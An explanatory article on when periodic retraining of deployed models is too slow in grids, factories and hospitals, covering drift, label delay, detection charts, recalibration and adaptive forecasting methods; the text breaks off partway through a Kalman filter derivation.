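# Running learning systems in power grids, factories and hospitals when periodic retraining is too slow

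## How deployed models are kept up to date

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it by running a procedure that sets the parameters so that the program's outputs match a record of past cases as closely as possible. An organisation deploys the model by using it on new cases. Grid operators use deployed models to forecast electricity demand, factories use them to estimate product quality and control equipment, and hospitals use them to identify patients whose condition may be getting worse.

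A deployed model relies on new cases resembling the data it was trained on, and sooner or later they stop doing so. Households put solar panels on their roofs, bearings wear, and doctors adopt a new drug. Such change is called drift, whether it occurs in the data the model receives or in the relation it has learned. The usual remedy is a retraining cycle, in which people collect recent data, then fit, test, approve and release a new version. A slow cycle is often enough. *Do global forecasting models require frequent retraining?* (2025) reports that forecasts stayed accurate and required less computing when retraining became less frequent. Periodic retraining is too slow when conditions change faster than people can complete the cycle, and in power grids, factories and hospitals several of the steps are slow for good reasons.

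### One demand forecast, from training data to control room

Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) must match electricity supply to demand from moment to moment, and it uses forecasts to plan for this. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025) lists energy security and monitoring spare capacity among the reasons for keeping forecasts accurate and current.

NESO's *Balancing Programme Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2025), a set of slides from May of that year, describes one of its demand-forecasting models. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, trained on about five years of data. Its inputs are regional demand and measured weather for the last seven days, forecast weather for the next two days, a national solar-power forecast based on satellite images, and the date, time and any special events. It predicts a range of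 likely demand, rather than a single figure, for each half hour of the next 48 hours. It produces a new forecast every 30 minutes by applying the same parameters to new measurements, which requires no learning.

People usually review and adjust a model's output before it reaches the control room. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern US states, describes its process in *Create Demand Forecast* (2023). The forecaster on duty gathers several weather forecasts, runs several demand models, checks how accurate each has been over the past seven days, gives each a weight and adjusts the blend by hand. The forecast is due by 05:30 and an update by 09:30. An off-shift forecaster or an analyst reviews the work daily. If actual demand differs from the forecast by more than 400 MW and the gap looks likely to last, the forecaster issues a new forecast. At PJM, another large US grid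 operator, dispatchers alter the forecast throughout their shift, and a forecast team reviews the errors every day and explains them in writing every month (*Short-Term Load Forecasting Overview*, 2023).

NESO scores its day-ahead forecast by averaging the gap between forecast and recorded demand over every half hour. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average error of 813 MW for that month, compared with 525 MW for July over the previous five years. An increase like that is a reason to look for drift, but does not prove that drift occurred. NESO named solar power as the largest influence, but also blamed weather-forecast errors, unusual behaviour in the heat and faults in its own IT.

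### One retraining cycle

If such figures persuade the forecasting team that its model needs an update, someone first has to collect and clean the data, which is more work than it sounds. NESO's *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* (2025) describes this work for a separate project, a minute-by-minute demand predictor for the control room. IBM cleaned three years of records on metering, prices, weather and grid frequency and passed its scripts to the University of Oxford.

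Data scientists then train the candidate version, an updated model that has not yet been released. This step is quick compared with the rest of the process. In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), training one model for all the grid connection points in the study took less than an hour, and producing a day-ahead forecast for all of them took less than a second on one graphics processor.

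A model must be tested on data that was not used to fit it. For a forecasting model, the test data must also come from after the training period, because a random sample would allow the model to train on data from later than the period it is tested on. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains a new model every month, using the latest month of data for validation and all earlier data for training, and the model then forecasts the period that follows. This split is a problem after a sudden change, because the newest records are the ones a team most wants to train on but also needs for checking the result.

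A candidate that passes usually runs alongside the current version for a while without affecting operations. NESO plans to keep running its older methods in parallel for a period to measure the improvement. In the minute-by-minute project, control-room experts assess the prototype themselves.

Whoever is responsible for the consequences gives approval. At ISO New England, the director of operations approves the forecasting procedure, which has a named owner and an expiry date two years ahead. Its revision log includes rewrites made after software changes.

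IT staff release the new version by connecting it to the systems that depend on it, and they should keep a way to return to the old one. Release can be the slowest step. In a roadmap, NESO scheduled the first release of its new national demand forecasting for between October and December 2025. In August 2026 it expected the release in the third quarter of 2026, and attributed the delay to a migration of its IT services and upgrades that Microsoft had enforced. Neither reason involved the time needed to fit the model, though a routine update should go faster than this rebuild.

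One forecasting vendor's *Model Retraining Schedule* sets retraining for every three months, or sooner after a significant change in the market. For its January 2025 release, the vendor also shortened the span of training data so that old market conditions would influence the model less.

### Locked, retrained and adapting models

A locked model keeps its parameters fixed in use, so the same input always gives the same output. A periodically retrained model is a series of locked models, each used until the next release. In a model that adapts in operation, the parameters, or corrections applied to the output, change during use without a full retraining cycle.

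*Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026) fitted models to demand on the French grid from 2018 to 2023 and tested them on demand from January 2024 to June 2026. It compared a static version of one statistical model with a version in which a Kalman filter, a method that revises estimates a little after each new observation, kept adjusting the model's terms. The adjusted version was noticeably more accurate. A system can also adapt without changing its original models. In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) trained seven forecasters once, kept them fixed, and added a light layer that recombines their outputs and shifts the combined forecast up or down after each day's demand comes in.

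These categories overlap in practice. The ISO New England forecaster who reweights the models each morning is manually adapting the system in operation, and some of the grid operator's neural networks rely mainly on the last two days of data. In *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2025), a Kalman filter adapts the model on a schedule, updating its parameters every Monday.

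Operators can also retrain a model when they detect a change in the data, rather than on a fixed schedule. Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection*, searched three years of electricity records from an office building for points where the pattern in the data changed. A neural network trained only on the records after the last such point had a mean absolute error 44% lower than one trained on all the training data. The search covered the training data and the test period was fixed, so the experiment is better evidence for discarding old records than for retraining a model in service.

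### Covariate shift and concept drift

A model predicts an outcome Y from inputs X. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) describes how likely each outcome is given the input. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X).

On a grid, a summer with far more hot days than the training years brings covariate shift, in which hot afternoons are more common but people use their air conditioning at a given temperature as before. Whether this hurts forecasts depends on how well the model fits hot days. PJM's demand is most sensitive to temperature on those days, when it changes by roughly 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit, against about 400 MW where it is least sensitive, so even a small percentage error in the learned slope can cause a large forecast error.

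Rooftop solar is the standard example of concept drift on a grid. Knowland (2023), in *Expanded Weather Analytics for 21-Day to Intra-Day Load Forecasting*, described its growth in New England from almost nothing before 2013 to nearly 6,000 MW. The operator cannot see most of this output in real time. The same hour and temperature now go with much lower midday demand on the grid, and forecasts have lost far more accuracy at midday than at night. One remedy was to add estimated solar output back into past demand, retrain on the corrected figures and subtract a solar forecast from the model's prediction. With solar added back, the average daily curves of 2013 and 2023 look alike. People's habits had changed rather little, and the drift depended on the choice of model inputs, which had left out solar output.

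A chemical plant might use a model to estimate product purity from temperatures, flows and the composition of the raw material. Switching to a supplier whose material has a composition rare in the training records causes covariate shift, because the inputs change but the chemistry does not. An ageing catalyst causes concept drift, because the same temperatures and flows now yield a less pure product. In a hospital, a model that flags patients at risk of deterioration undergoes covariate shift when a new geriatric ward raises the average age of patients. It undergoes concept drift if a new treatment lowers the risk for patients with the same age and readings.

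Either kind of change can be sudden or gradual. Wang and colleagues describe how the first COVID-19 lockdown disrupted French electricity demand within days, whereas solar panels changed demand in New England over a decade. A broken data feed can resemble either a sudden or a gradual change. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a detector that monitors only the error rate may not distinguish corrupted data from true concept drift, and retraining on corrupted data would build the fault into the next version of the model.

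### Label delay

Checking a prediction requires the true outcome, which machine-learning engineers call the label. Label delay is the time between a prediction and when its label becomes known. If the delay is τ, the newest prediction anyone can check at time t was made at t − τ.

Electricity demand is one of the best cases for checking forecasts quickly. NESO publishes an initial demand figure within 15 minutes of the end of each half hour, so it can check a forecast for the next few hours on the same day. The day-ahead forecast comes out between 09:00 and 10:00 and can be checked about 15 to 39 hours later, depending on the half hour. The initial figure is only indicative and includes metering faults. Administrative processes can add further delay. The French set-up in *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* assumes that each Monday's delivery of demand records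 stops at the previous Friday night, so the newest record is more than two days old when it arrives.

Labels can arrive late. A plant laboratory typically needs hours to analyse a quality sample, and patient outcomes may take weeks or months. Because a 90-day outcome cannot be known sooner, hospitals sometimes use an earlier substitute, such as readmission within 30 days. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) discusses this option. Some labels never arrive, for instance when a patient moves away. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) accounts for this by allowing an infinite delay in its definitions.

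Delayed labels postpone the detection of concept drift, because it appears only when inputs are paired with their outcomes. They don't affect the detection of covariate shift, which appears in the inputs alone, and those are available immediately. In a test in *What Changed?* (2026), delaying the labels by 1,000 or 2,000 samples moved the detection of concept drift from sample 1,300 to sample 2,300 or 3,300, but did not change when covariate shift was detected.

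Monitoring inputs is useful but no substitute for labels. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier whose precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. A detector that used labels lagged by several steps when the labels arrived a week late, and never fired when they arrived a month late. The simulation covered little more than a month, so a month's delay left the detector almost no time to respond. A hospital also can't use labels to detect drift until they arrive.

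### Why the evidence belongs to one version

Before a hospital or plant relies on a model, its engineers often have to explain why that is safe. They can do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that an alarm for patient deterioration is safe on a given hospital's adult wards. Narrower claims support it, such as that the alarm catches enough true cases, that nurses can cope with the false alarms, and that the ward has a procedure for when the software fails. Each of these claims needs evidence, such as test results, a hazard analysis or training records.

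Much of that evidence describes one particular version of the model. If a test on 2,000 past patients measured how many cases version 3 caught, and version 4 has different parameters, the accuracy figures and any conclusions drawn from them do not carry over, though the ward procedure and the nurses' training may. When a model adapts every day, the evidence will always describe an earlier version, unless the argument covers the rule by which the model changes and the limits on that change.

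European medical-device law also relies on documented tests. The manufacturer compiles a technical file with validation results and a risk analysis. For many devices, the file is then examined by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess them. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of guidance on continuous validation of adaptive algorithms among the challenges that existing rules may not fully address.

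### How these sectors differ from a web service

Some software companies have largely eliminated the wait between model versions. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Every 1.5 to 2 hours, its makers release a new model, collect users' reactions and train the next one. The ride-hailing company Lyft matches drivers to riders with a system that learns continuously from the outcomes. Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should never stop learning if feedback keeps arriving after deployment and the world is too complex for any fixed model to capture.

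Their condition about feedback holds well for a load forecast and much less well for a patient outcome. The larger difference is how much harm a mistake can do. A programmer can dismiss a bad code suggestion with a keystroke, which also provides useful training data, but a wrong reactor setting or a missed alarm on a ward can injure people. Nobody may try a dangerous temperature, or withhold alarms from a random half of the patients, just to find out what happens. Even Lyft ran extensive experiments before its worldwide release, and its engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". In a plant or a hospital, someone has to approve the algorithm, sometimes an outside body, and they need time to examine it before they sign.

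The danger also depends on whether errors can be corrected before they have physical effects. The largest single error in NESO's day-ahead forecast in July 2026 was 4.1 GW, more than an eighth of the month's peak demand, yet NESO recorded no frequency or voltage excursions that month. Operators have hours to compensate for an error in a day-ahead forecast, using newer forecasts, spare generation and their own judgement, but they don't have that time when a model sets a valve directly.

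## How to tell that a retraining schedule is too slow

A retraining schedule is too slow if a deployed model can cause more harm or cost than its operator can accept before the next version arrives. Many schedules are easily fast enough. For retail sales, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that the best retraining interval for point forecasts was three to four weeks on one dataset and eight to ten weeks on another. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that forecasts also stayed stable with less frequent retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the full cost of retraining against the cost of the mistakes an old model makes. To make that comparison for a particular grid, plant or ward, a team has to know how fast conditions change and how long its own retraining cycle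 takes.

### Measuring the two speeds

The team can measure the speed of change by testing old versions of the model on later data. It takes a version released a year ago, keeps the parameters fixed and measures its error on every week since. Some weeks are hard for any model, so the team subtracts the error of a freshly fitted model on the same weeks. The difference is the excess error due to age. The team repeats this for several old versions and plots excess error against age. If the line climbs steadily, its slope is the drift rate r, for example in percentage points of error per day. If the line stays flat and then jumps, the team records the size of the jumps and how often they occur.

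Two numbers describe the retraining cycle. P is the number of days between the start of one retraining and the start of the next. L is the number of days from the last day of training data to the day the new version goes live. Teams can easily underestimate L by counting the computing time but leaving out testing, approval and release.

### The delay built into a schedule

Suppose retraining starts every P days and each new model is released L days after its retraining starts. If an abrupt change arrives at a random time, the next start is P/2 days away on average, so the outdated model stays in use for an average of P/2 + L days. If the change comes just after a start, the outdated model stays in use for P + L days. With monthly retraining (P = 30) and a ten-day pipeline (L = 10), the wait averages 25 days and can reach 40.

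Even this is slightly optimistic. If conditions change one day before retraining starts, a new version goes live 11 days after the change, but it has been trained on only one day of data from the new conditions. The first version trained on a month of such data goes live 41 days after the change.

On a model's first day in use, its newest training data are L days old, and on its last day they are L + P days old, so their age averages L + P/2. If drift is steady and each day of age adds r to the error, the excess error averages r(L + P/2) and peaks at r(L + P). At a drift rate of 0.02 percentage points a day, the monthly schedule above adds 0.5 points of error on average and 0.8 at the end of each cycle. Cutting one day from the pipeline delay L reduces the average as much as cutting two days from the retraining interval P. The excess error never falls below rL, however often the team retrains.

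The formulas assume that every retraining starts on time. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated a pipeline that could handle only one retraining at a time. When a retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520 to reach users, the system silently skipped every other planned retraining.

### Why a prompt refit can fail

The formulas also assume that a new version fully absorbs the change. Suppose a model predicts the average demand over the last three years, or 1,095 days. Demand drops by 10%, and the team retrains 30 days later. The new conditions make up 30/1,095, or 2.7%, of the data, so retraining corrects only about 0.27 points of the 10-point drop. The other 9.7 points of error remain, even though the pipeline worked correctly. At this pace, the average would take a year and a half to get halfway to the new level.

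The same problem occurs under steady drift. The average day in a window of W days is about W/2 days older than the newest one, so the excess error of a plain average becomes r(L + P/2 + W/2). With a three-year window, the window contributes about 548 days of staleness and the schedule 25. Real forecasting models react faster than a plain average because inputs such as last week's demand reflect part of the change. But a team that halves its retraining interval and keeps its three-year window may still leave most of the staleness in place.

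*ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) studies the German market for reserve power, which grid operators buy to cover sudden imbalances. Weekly or monthly retraining barely changed the revenue from bids based on price forecasts, and reduced it for some models. The paper attributes this to the small share of new data, at most a seventh of the dataset. The market may also have changed too little during the test for retraining to matter.

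The remedy is to drop old data, as Pawar and colleagues did with their office-building records, or to give it less weight. But a shorter window holds fewer cases and may not include a winter.

### How long detection takes

A team can also retrain when it has evidence of a change, rather than on a fixed schedule, but it then has to allow for the time detection takes. A standard tool for detecting changes is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page proposed in 1954. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes its use in both quality control and concept drift detection.

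The chart takes a stream of numbers, such as daily forecast errors. For each error, the team subtracts the normal mean and divides by the normal standard deviation, which gives y. It then updates a running sum

C(i) = max(0, C(i−1) + y(i) − k),

starting from zero, and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The constant k is usually half the size of the shift the team wants to catch. It pulls the sum down as long as nothing has changed. The reset at zero keeps a long run of good days from masking a new run of bad ones. A second sum, built the same way, watches for shifts in the other direction.

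*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through an example with 15 values, where k = 0.5 is subtracted at each step and the alarm limit is h = 5. The first seven values come from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and from the eighth value on, the mean is about 56.5. After seven values the sum is 0.14. The eighth value lies 1.95 standard deviations above 50, so the sum rises to 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. It then climbs to 2.99, 4.35 and 4.98, and passes the limit at 5.91 on the twelfth value, the fifth after the shift. None of the 15 values lies more than three standard deviations from 50, so a chart that checks each value separately against that threshold would have raised no alarm.

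The chapter also lists how many observations each chart needs, on average, before it raises an alarm:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Single values beyond 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With one error figure a day, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 15 months and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about ten days. With one figure a week, it takes about ten weeks to detect the same shift.

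The limit h sets the balance between detection speed and false alarms. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum climbs by about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per observation, so raising h from 5 to 6 delays detection by about two observations, but it also makes false alarms much rarer. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, approximates the average time to a false alarm on a one-sided chart as (e^b − b − 1)/(2k²), where b = 2k(h + 1.166). A two-sided chart raises false alarms twice as often, so it gives one in 469 observations for h = 5, close to the table's 465, and one in about 1,290 for h = 6. Clinical risk models show the same trade-off. In *KAISEN* (2026), doubling the limit reduced the test runs with false alarms from 11 to 3 out of 48, and the detected shifts from 41 to 38.

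All these figures depend on successive errors being independent. Forecast errors often aren't, because one heatwave can spoil several days of forecasts in a row. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gave one every 38 when half of each deviation carried over into the next. The usual remedy is to model this carry-over and run the chart on the errors that remain.

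### Scheduled against triggered retraining

If an alarm starts the retraining, the wait for a new version after an abrupt change is τ + D + L, where τ is the label delay, D is the detection time and L is the pipeline time. On average, this is shorter than the wait under a schedule with period P when τ + D is less than P/2. With daily errors, a one-day label delay and the ten-day pipeline, a shift of one standard deviation produces a new version after about 21 days, compared with an average of 25 for monthly retraining. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 49 days, longer than the schedule's worst case of 40. Alarms are therefore better suited to large changes than to small ones, which a schedule handles sooner.

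Dasari compared scheduled with triggered retraining in 3,933 simulated runs, using a simple linear classifier on artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan records. Each policy could retrain the model only a fixed number of times. On the artificial data, with the model frozen between retrainings, the schedule averaged 70.3% accuracy after an abrupt change. A trigger based on the recent error rate averaged 61.8%, and ADWIN, a statistical test that compares older errors with newer ones, averaged 61.4%. Under gradual drift, the schedule beat ADWIN by 16 percentage points. The triggers did better than the schedule only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that difference was not statistically significant.

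The triggers lost mainly because they used their retrainings badly. The error-rate trigger used 66% to 77% of its allowed retrainings responding to noise before anything had changed, while ADWIN used only 30% of its allowed retrainings under gradual drift. A slow pipeline raised the error-rate trigger's accuracy after an abrupt change from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the pipeline was often too busy to act on false alarms. A minimum waiting time between retrainings might have the same effect.

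The hard cap on retrainings in that study made false alarms unusually harmful, because each one used up a retraining. In *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026), which forecasts the load on cloud servers, an alarm led to only one small adjustment to the model. The trigger fired when the average of recent errors exceeded the average on held-out data. After an artificial jump in load, the method made 42 updates and had a mean absolute error of 0.167, compared with 0.170 for a fixed schedule with 43 updates and 0.178 for no updates. Of three standard detectors tested on the same errors, ADWIN and one other never fired, and the third, a cumulative-sum test, fired once. A team should test any detector on the team's own past errors before relying on it.

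Software can also learn when to retrain. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a policy that chose between waiting and updating a flight-delay classifier when labels arrived late. The policy made few updates, and the classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.21, against 0.17 under a fixed schedule. But both scores were lower than the 0.30 or so that would have come from labelling every flight as late, since about 17.5% of flights were late. The result is therefore weak evidence about when to retrain a good classifier.

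### Why retraining more often is no simple cure

Shortly after a shift, a model has few new cases to learn from. Suppose a hospital sees 400 patients a month and 5% of them deteriorate. The first month under new conditions yields 20 deteriorations, which are usable only once the outcomes are known. If an updated model catches 16 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 90%. Refitting on so few cases can also make the model worse. On the loan data, Dasari found that a model that already learned from every case scored 71.5% without retraining and 70.2% with scheduled retraining, because each refit on a small recent sample discarded what the model had learned earlier.

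New training can also erase old abilities. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) taught a language model several sets of facts one after another. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set, compared with 84.8% when each update included a sample of the earlier material. A load model that trains only on summer data runs a similar risk in November, although forecasting electricity demand is very different from recalling facts. Including old data protects against forgetting but also causes the dilution described above, so a team has to choose how much to include.

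Each update also invalidates the old version's test results. Liu and colleagues call this "loss of certification" and consider it, rather than computing time, the main drawback of updating a released model. Their method allows the original file to be recovered bit for bit, but they do not claim that its validation applies to the updated model. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) points out that fully re-evaluating each new version is often too slow or expensive, or impossible because the original data are no longer available.

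A team can often reuse its task definitions and scoring procedures, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), but moving from monthly to weekly retraining still raises the number of evaluations from 12 to 52 a year. If each evaluation takes ten days and they can't overlap, new models will arrive faster than the team can evaluate them, creating the kind of queue that Dasari simulated.

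### Is a fixed model safer than one that keeps learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that these problems justify abandoning the retraining cycle where feedback is available. They address the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish its limits before release. They reply that in a changing world, any fixed policy eventually either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. In one experiment, a program had to hold a simulated pendulum upright while the pendulum's joint gradually rusted. The program that kept learning held it up throughout. Frozen copies, saved every 30,000 steps, had not learned to push hard enough against the friction that built up later. Without rust, the frozen copies did as well as the learner once it had mastered the task.

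The pendulum experiment is good evidence that a frozen controller can fail as a machine wears, but it gives little reason to think continual learning is safe, because a falling pendulum injures nobody and the program always received a correct score. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems whose feedback can be trusted, and acknowledge that a degrading sensor could corrupt what the system learns. The realistic alternative to continual learning is a locked model with monitoring, a fallback and a replacement in preparation, since few grids, plants or hospitals would leave a model frozen for good.

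The case for fixed versions is that a system must stay unchanged long enough to be tested. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that monitoring cannot replace evidence gathered before deployment, because letting a high-stakes system cause consequences in order to learn whether it is safe "simply relocates the cost of uncertainty". To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, an operator needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. A system that makes one decision every half hour takes about two months to produce that many. If its parameters change daily, each version makes only 48 decisions before it is replaced.

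A locked model cannot be tested exhaustively, however, because nobody can test every combination of weather, load and worn equipment, and all test cases come from the past. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) points out that a record of failure-free operation depends on the conditions as well as the system. Its example is a self-driving car that runs the same software in winter and summer. The paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet calculates that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. The test report of a locked model therefore also becomes weaker evidence as conditions drift.

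A locked model keeps behaving the same way, but it can become unsafe as conditions change. Its operator can at least run it on recent data and measure how much its performance has degraded. Nobody can test next week's version of a continual learner today, but engineers can examine the limits on its updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region of parameter values within which a model provably keeps a required level of performance, subject to sampling error, and force every update to stay inside it. Their guarantee covers performance on the old task. After concept drift, the old relation between inputs and outputs no longer holds, so such a limit can prevent forgetting but cannot show that the model has adapted correctly.

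### A decision rule

The people responsible for the operation first set two tolerances: m, the largest excess error they can accept, and T, the longest they can keep running the outdated model after an abrupt change. T may be weeks if staff check and adjust every forecast, or minutes if the model controls a valve.

A schedule is fast enough if r(L + P) is at most m, P + L is at most T, and a replay confirms that refitting restores accuracy. These conditions use the worst case because an average would hide the accuracy lost in the last days of each cycle. With retraining every 30 days (P = 30), a 10-day pipeline (L = 10) and a tolerance of one percentage point, the schedule can handle drift of up to 0.025 points a day. At 0.05 points a day, the team would have to retrain every ten days, and test and approve each version at that pace. Shortening the pipeline is usually the better first step.

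Drift-triggered retraining is enough if the problem is abrupt change, P + L exceeds T, and τ + D + L does not exceed T. D should be the time needed to detect the smallest change that matters, and enough labelled cases must have arrived by the time of detection to fit and test a candidate model. Scheduled retraining should continue alongside the triggers, because triggers work least well on slow drift.

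The model has to adapt in operation when the pipeline itself is too slow, either because rL exceeds m or because τ + D + L exceeds T even with a well-tuned detector. In the example, this happens when drift exceeds 0.1 points a day. Retraining more often cannot help then, so the operator has to choose which part of the model may change between releases. Adaptation also needs trustworthy feedback that arrives well within T. If the labels take longer than that, no method that learns from outcomes can respond in time, and the operator needs a fallback or a human decision until they arrive.

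## Choosing which part of the model may change

The part of a model that may change between releases can range from a single offset applied to every prediction to every weight in a neural network. Changing a small part needs few labelled cases and leaves most earlier test results valid, but it can repair only simple errors. Changing a large part can repair almost any error if there is enough data, but it can also damage parts of the model that were working.

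### Recalibrating the output

The smallest change leaves the model alone and corrects its output. A hospital's risk model may still rank patients correctly while all its probabilities are too high. Recalibration takes past predictions p and their outcomes, and fits

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Intercept recalibration fits a and keeps b at 1. Fitting b as well corrects predictions that are too spread out or too bunched together.

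In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how much data this takes. They used a 2015 survey of US high-school students to fit a score that identifies, from 14 questions, those who had attempted suicide in the past year. They then froze the score. Through 2023 it ranked students about as well as before, but it overestimated the risk in three of the four later surveys. The correction for 2017 was a = −0.266, which turns a predicted 10% into 7.8%.

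With 250 newly labelled students, of whom typically 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, refitting all the coefficients made the ranking worse than freezing the score. Adjusting only *a* beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Even adjusting *a* required a fair amount of data. The adjusted score met the study's calibration standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 labels, and in at least 92% with 2,000. In 2021 the frozen score was already well calibrated, and updating it on small samples only added noise.

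Changing only the intercept keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so a team can reuse its ranking results. The team still has to recheck calibration and the number of alarms, because more or fewer patients will cross a fixed threshold. Recalibration fails when the order has become wrong, for instance because a new treatment has halved the risk for only one group of patients. *Learning from drops*, a review of AI in cancer liquid biopsies, recommends simple recalibration when the ranking is still good and re-estimating the coefficients when the relations between predictors and outcome differ substantially.

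### Exponential forgetting

Where outcomes arrive continually, as they do for electricity demand, an operator can revise a correction after each one. Exponential forgetting does this with one line of arithmetic. If y(t) is the newest value and m(t) the running estimate, then

m(t) = γ · m(t−1) + (1 − γ) · y(t).

The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the newest value has weight 1, the one before it has weight γ, the one before that γ², and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the method's memory. The memory is about 20 steps with γ = 0.95 and about 10 with γ = 0.90. Values older than this still have some influence. At γ = 0.95, the last 20 values carry 64% of the total weight and older values carry the other 36%.

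If the true level has been 100 for a long time and drops to 90, the estimate n steps later is 90 + 10γⁿ. After fourteen steps, it is about 94.9 with γ = 0.95, roughly halfway to the new level, and 92.3 with γ = 0.90. If each value arrives seven steps late, the estimate with γ = 0.95 is still at 97.0 fourteen steps after the drop.

The faster setting has more noise. If single values scatter around the true level with variance σ², and independently of each other, the estimate has variance

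σ²(1 − γ)²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

The factor (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) is 0.026 for γ = 0.95 and 0.053 for γ = 0.90. If single values have a standard deviation of 5, the slower estimate (γ = 0.95) has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the faster one (γ = 0.90) has 1.15, even if nothing has changed.

The same weighting works for a model with several coefficients, where engineers call it recursive least squares with forgetting. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020) write in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* that its performance is often extremely sensitive to the forgetting factor, and that users typically find a suitable value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error.

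### Correcting and reweighting fixed models

A team that runs several forecasting models can keep them all fixed and adapt only how it combines them. One way is to take a weighted average that favours the models that did well recently. This average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so it can't correct an error that all the models share. If demand collapses and every forecast is at least 5% too high, the average will also be at least 5% too high.

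Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding a layer that fits an unrestricted combination of their seven fixed models' forecasts, plus a constant term. The layer updates its eight coefficients from the forecasts and outcomes, using least squares with exponential forgetting. Because there are so few coefficients, a few weeks of daily outcomes can adjust the combination usefully. Tests of the individual models stay valid, but the team has to test the combination rule by replaying it over past data, including upheavals. The method fails when all the models make the same mistakes. On two datasets where their errors were nearly identical, it improved accuracy by less than 0.5%.

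Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that makes the choice of memory precise. Over T steps, the total squared error of the adaptive combination is at most

E + C₁dT/h + C₂hP + smaller terms.

E is the total squared error of any sequence of combinations chosen for comparison, even in hindsight. P is the total distance its coefficients move, d is the number of coefficients, h = 1/(1 − γ) is the memory, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The term C₁dT/h shrinks as memory grows, because each estimate uses more data. The term C₂hP grows with memory, because old data make the estimate lag behind the right coefficients as they change. The two terms balance when h is proportional to √(dT/P), so if the coefficients move four times as far, the best memory is half as long.

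Nobody can calculate that memory in advance, because P includes movement that has not happened yet. A team can estimate P from earlier years, but an estimate from quiet years gives a long memory, which is wrong for a sudden break. For French electricity demand, the best single memory in hindsight was about 44 days during the first COVID-19 lockdown and more than 3,000 days afterwards.

A team can get around the problem by running several memories side by side. Wang and colleagues run 15, with lengths from 20 to 5,000 days, each longer than the last by the same factor. They weight these and the uncorrected forecasts by their past errors. If the best memory length lies in that range, one of the 15 is always fairly close to it. Their bound holds only if the coefficients stay within a fixed limit, which forgetting alone does not guarantee.

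### Tracking coefficients with a Kalman filter

If a team has some idea of which influences will change, it can adapt coefficients inside the model. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) start from a model that adds up separate effects, such as curves for temperature and the time of year. They fix the shape of every effect and multiply each by a coefficient that may change, which leaves ten coefficients to track for each half hour of the day.

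Let f be the list of current values of the frozen effects, θ the coefficients, and ŷ the resulting forecast. When the true demand y arrives, the Kalman filter updates

K = Pf / (fᵀPf + σ²)

θ ← θ + K(y − ŷ)

P ← P − KfᵀP + Q.

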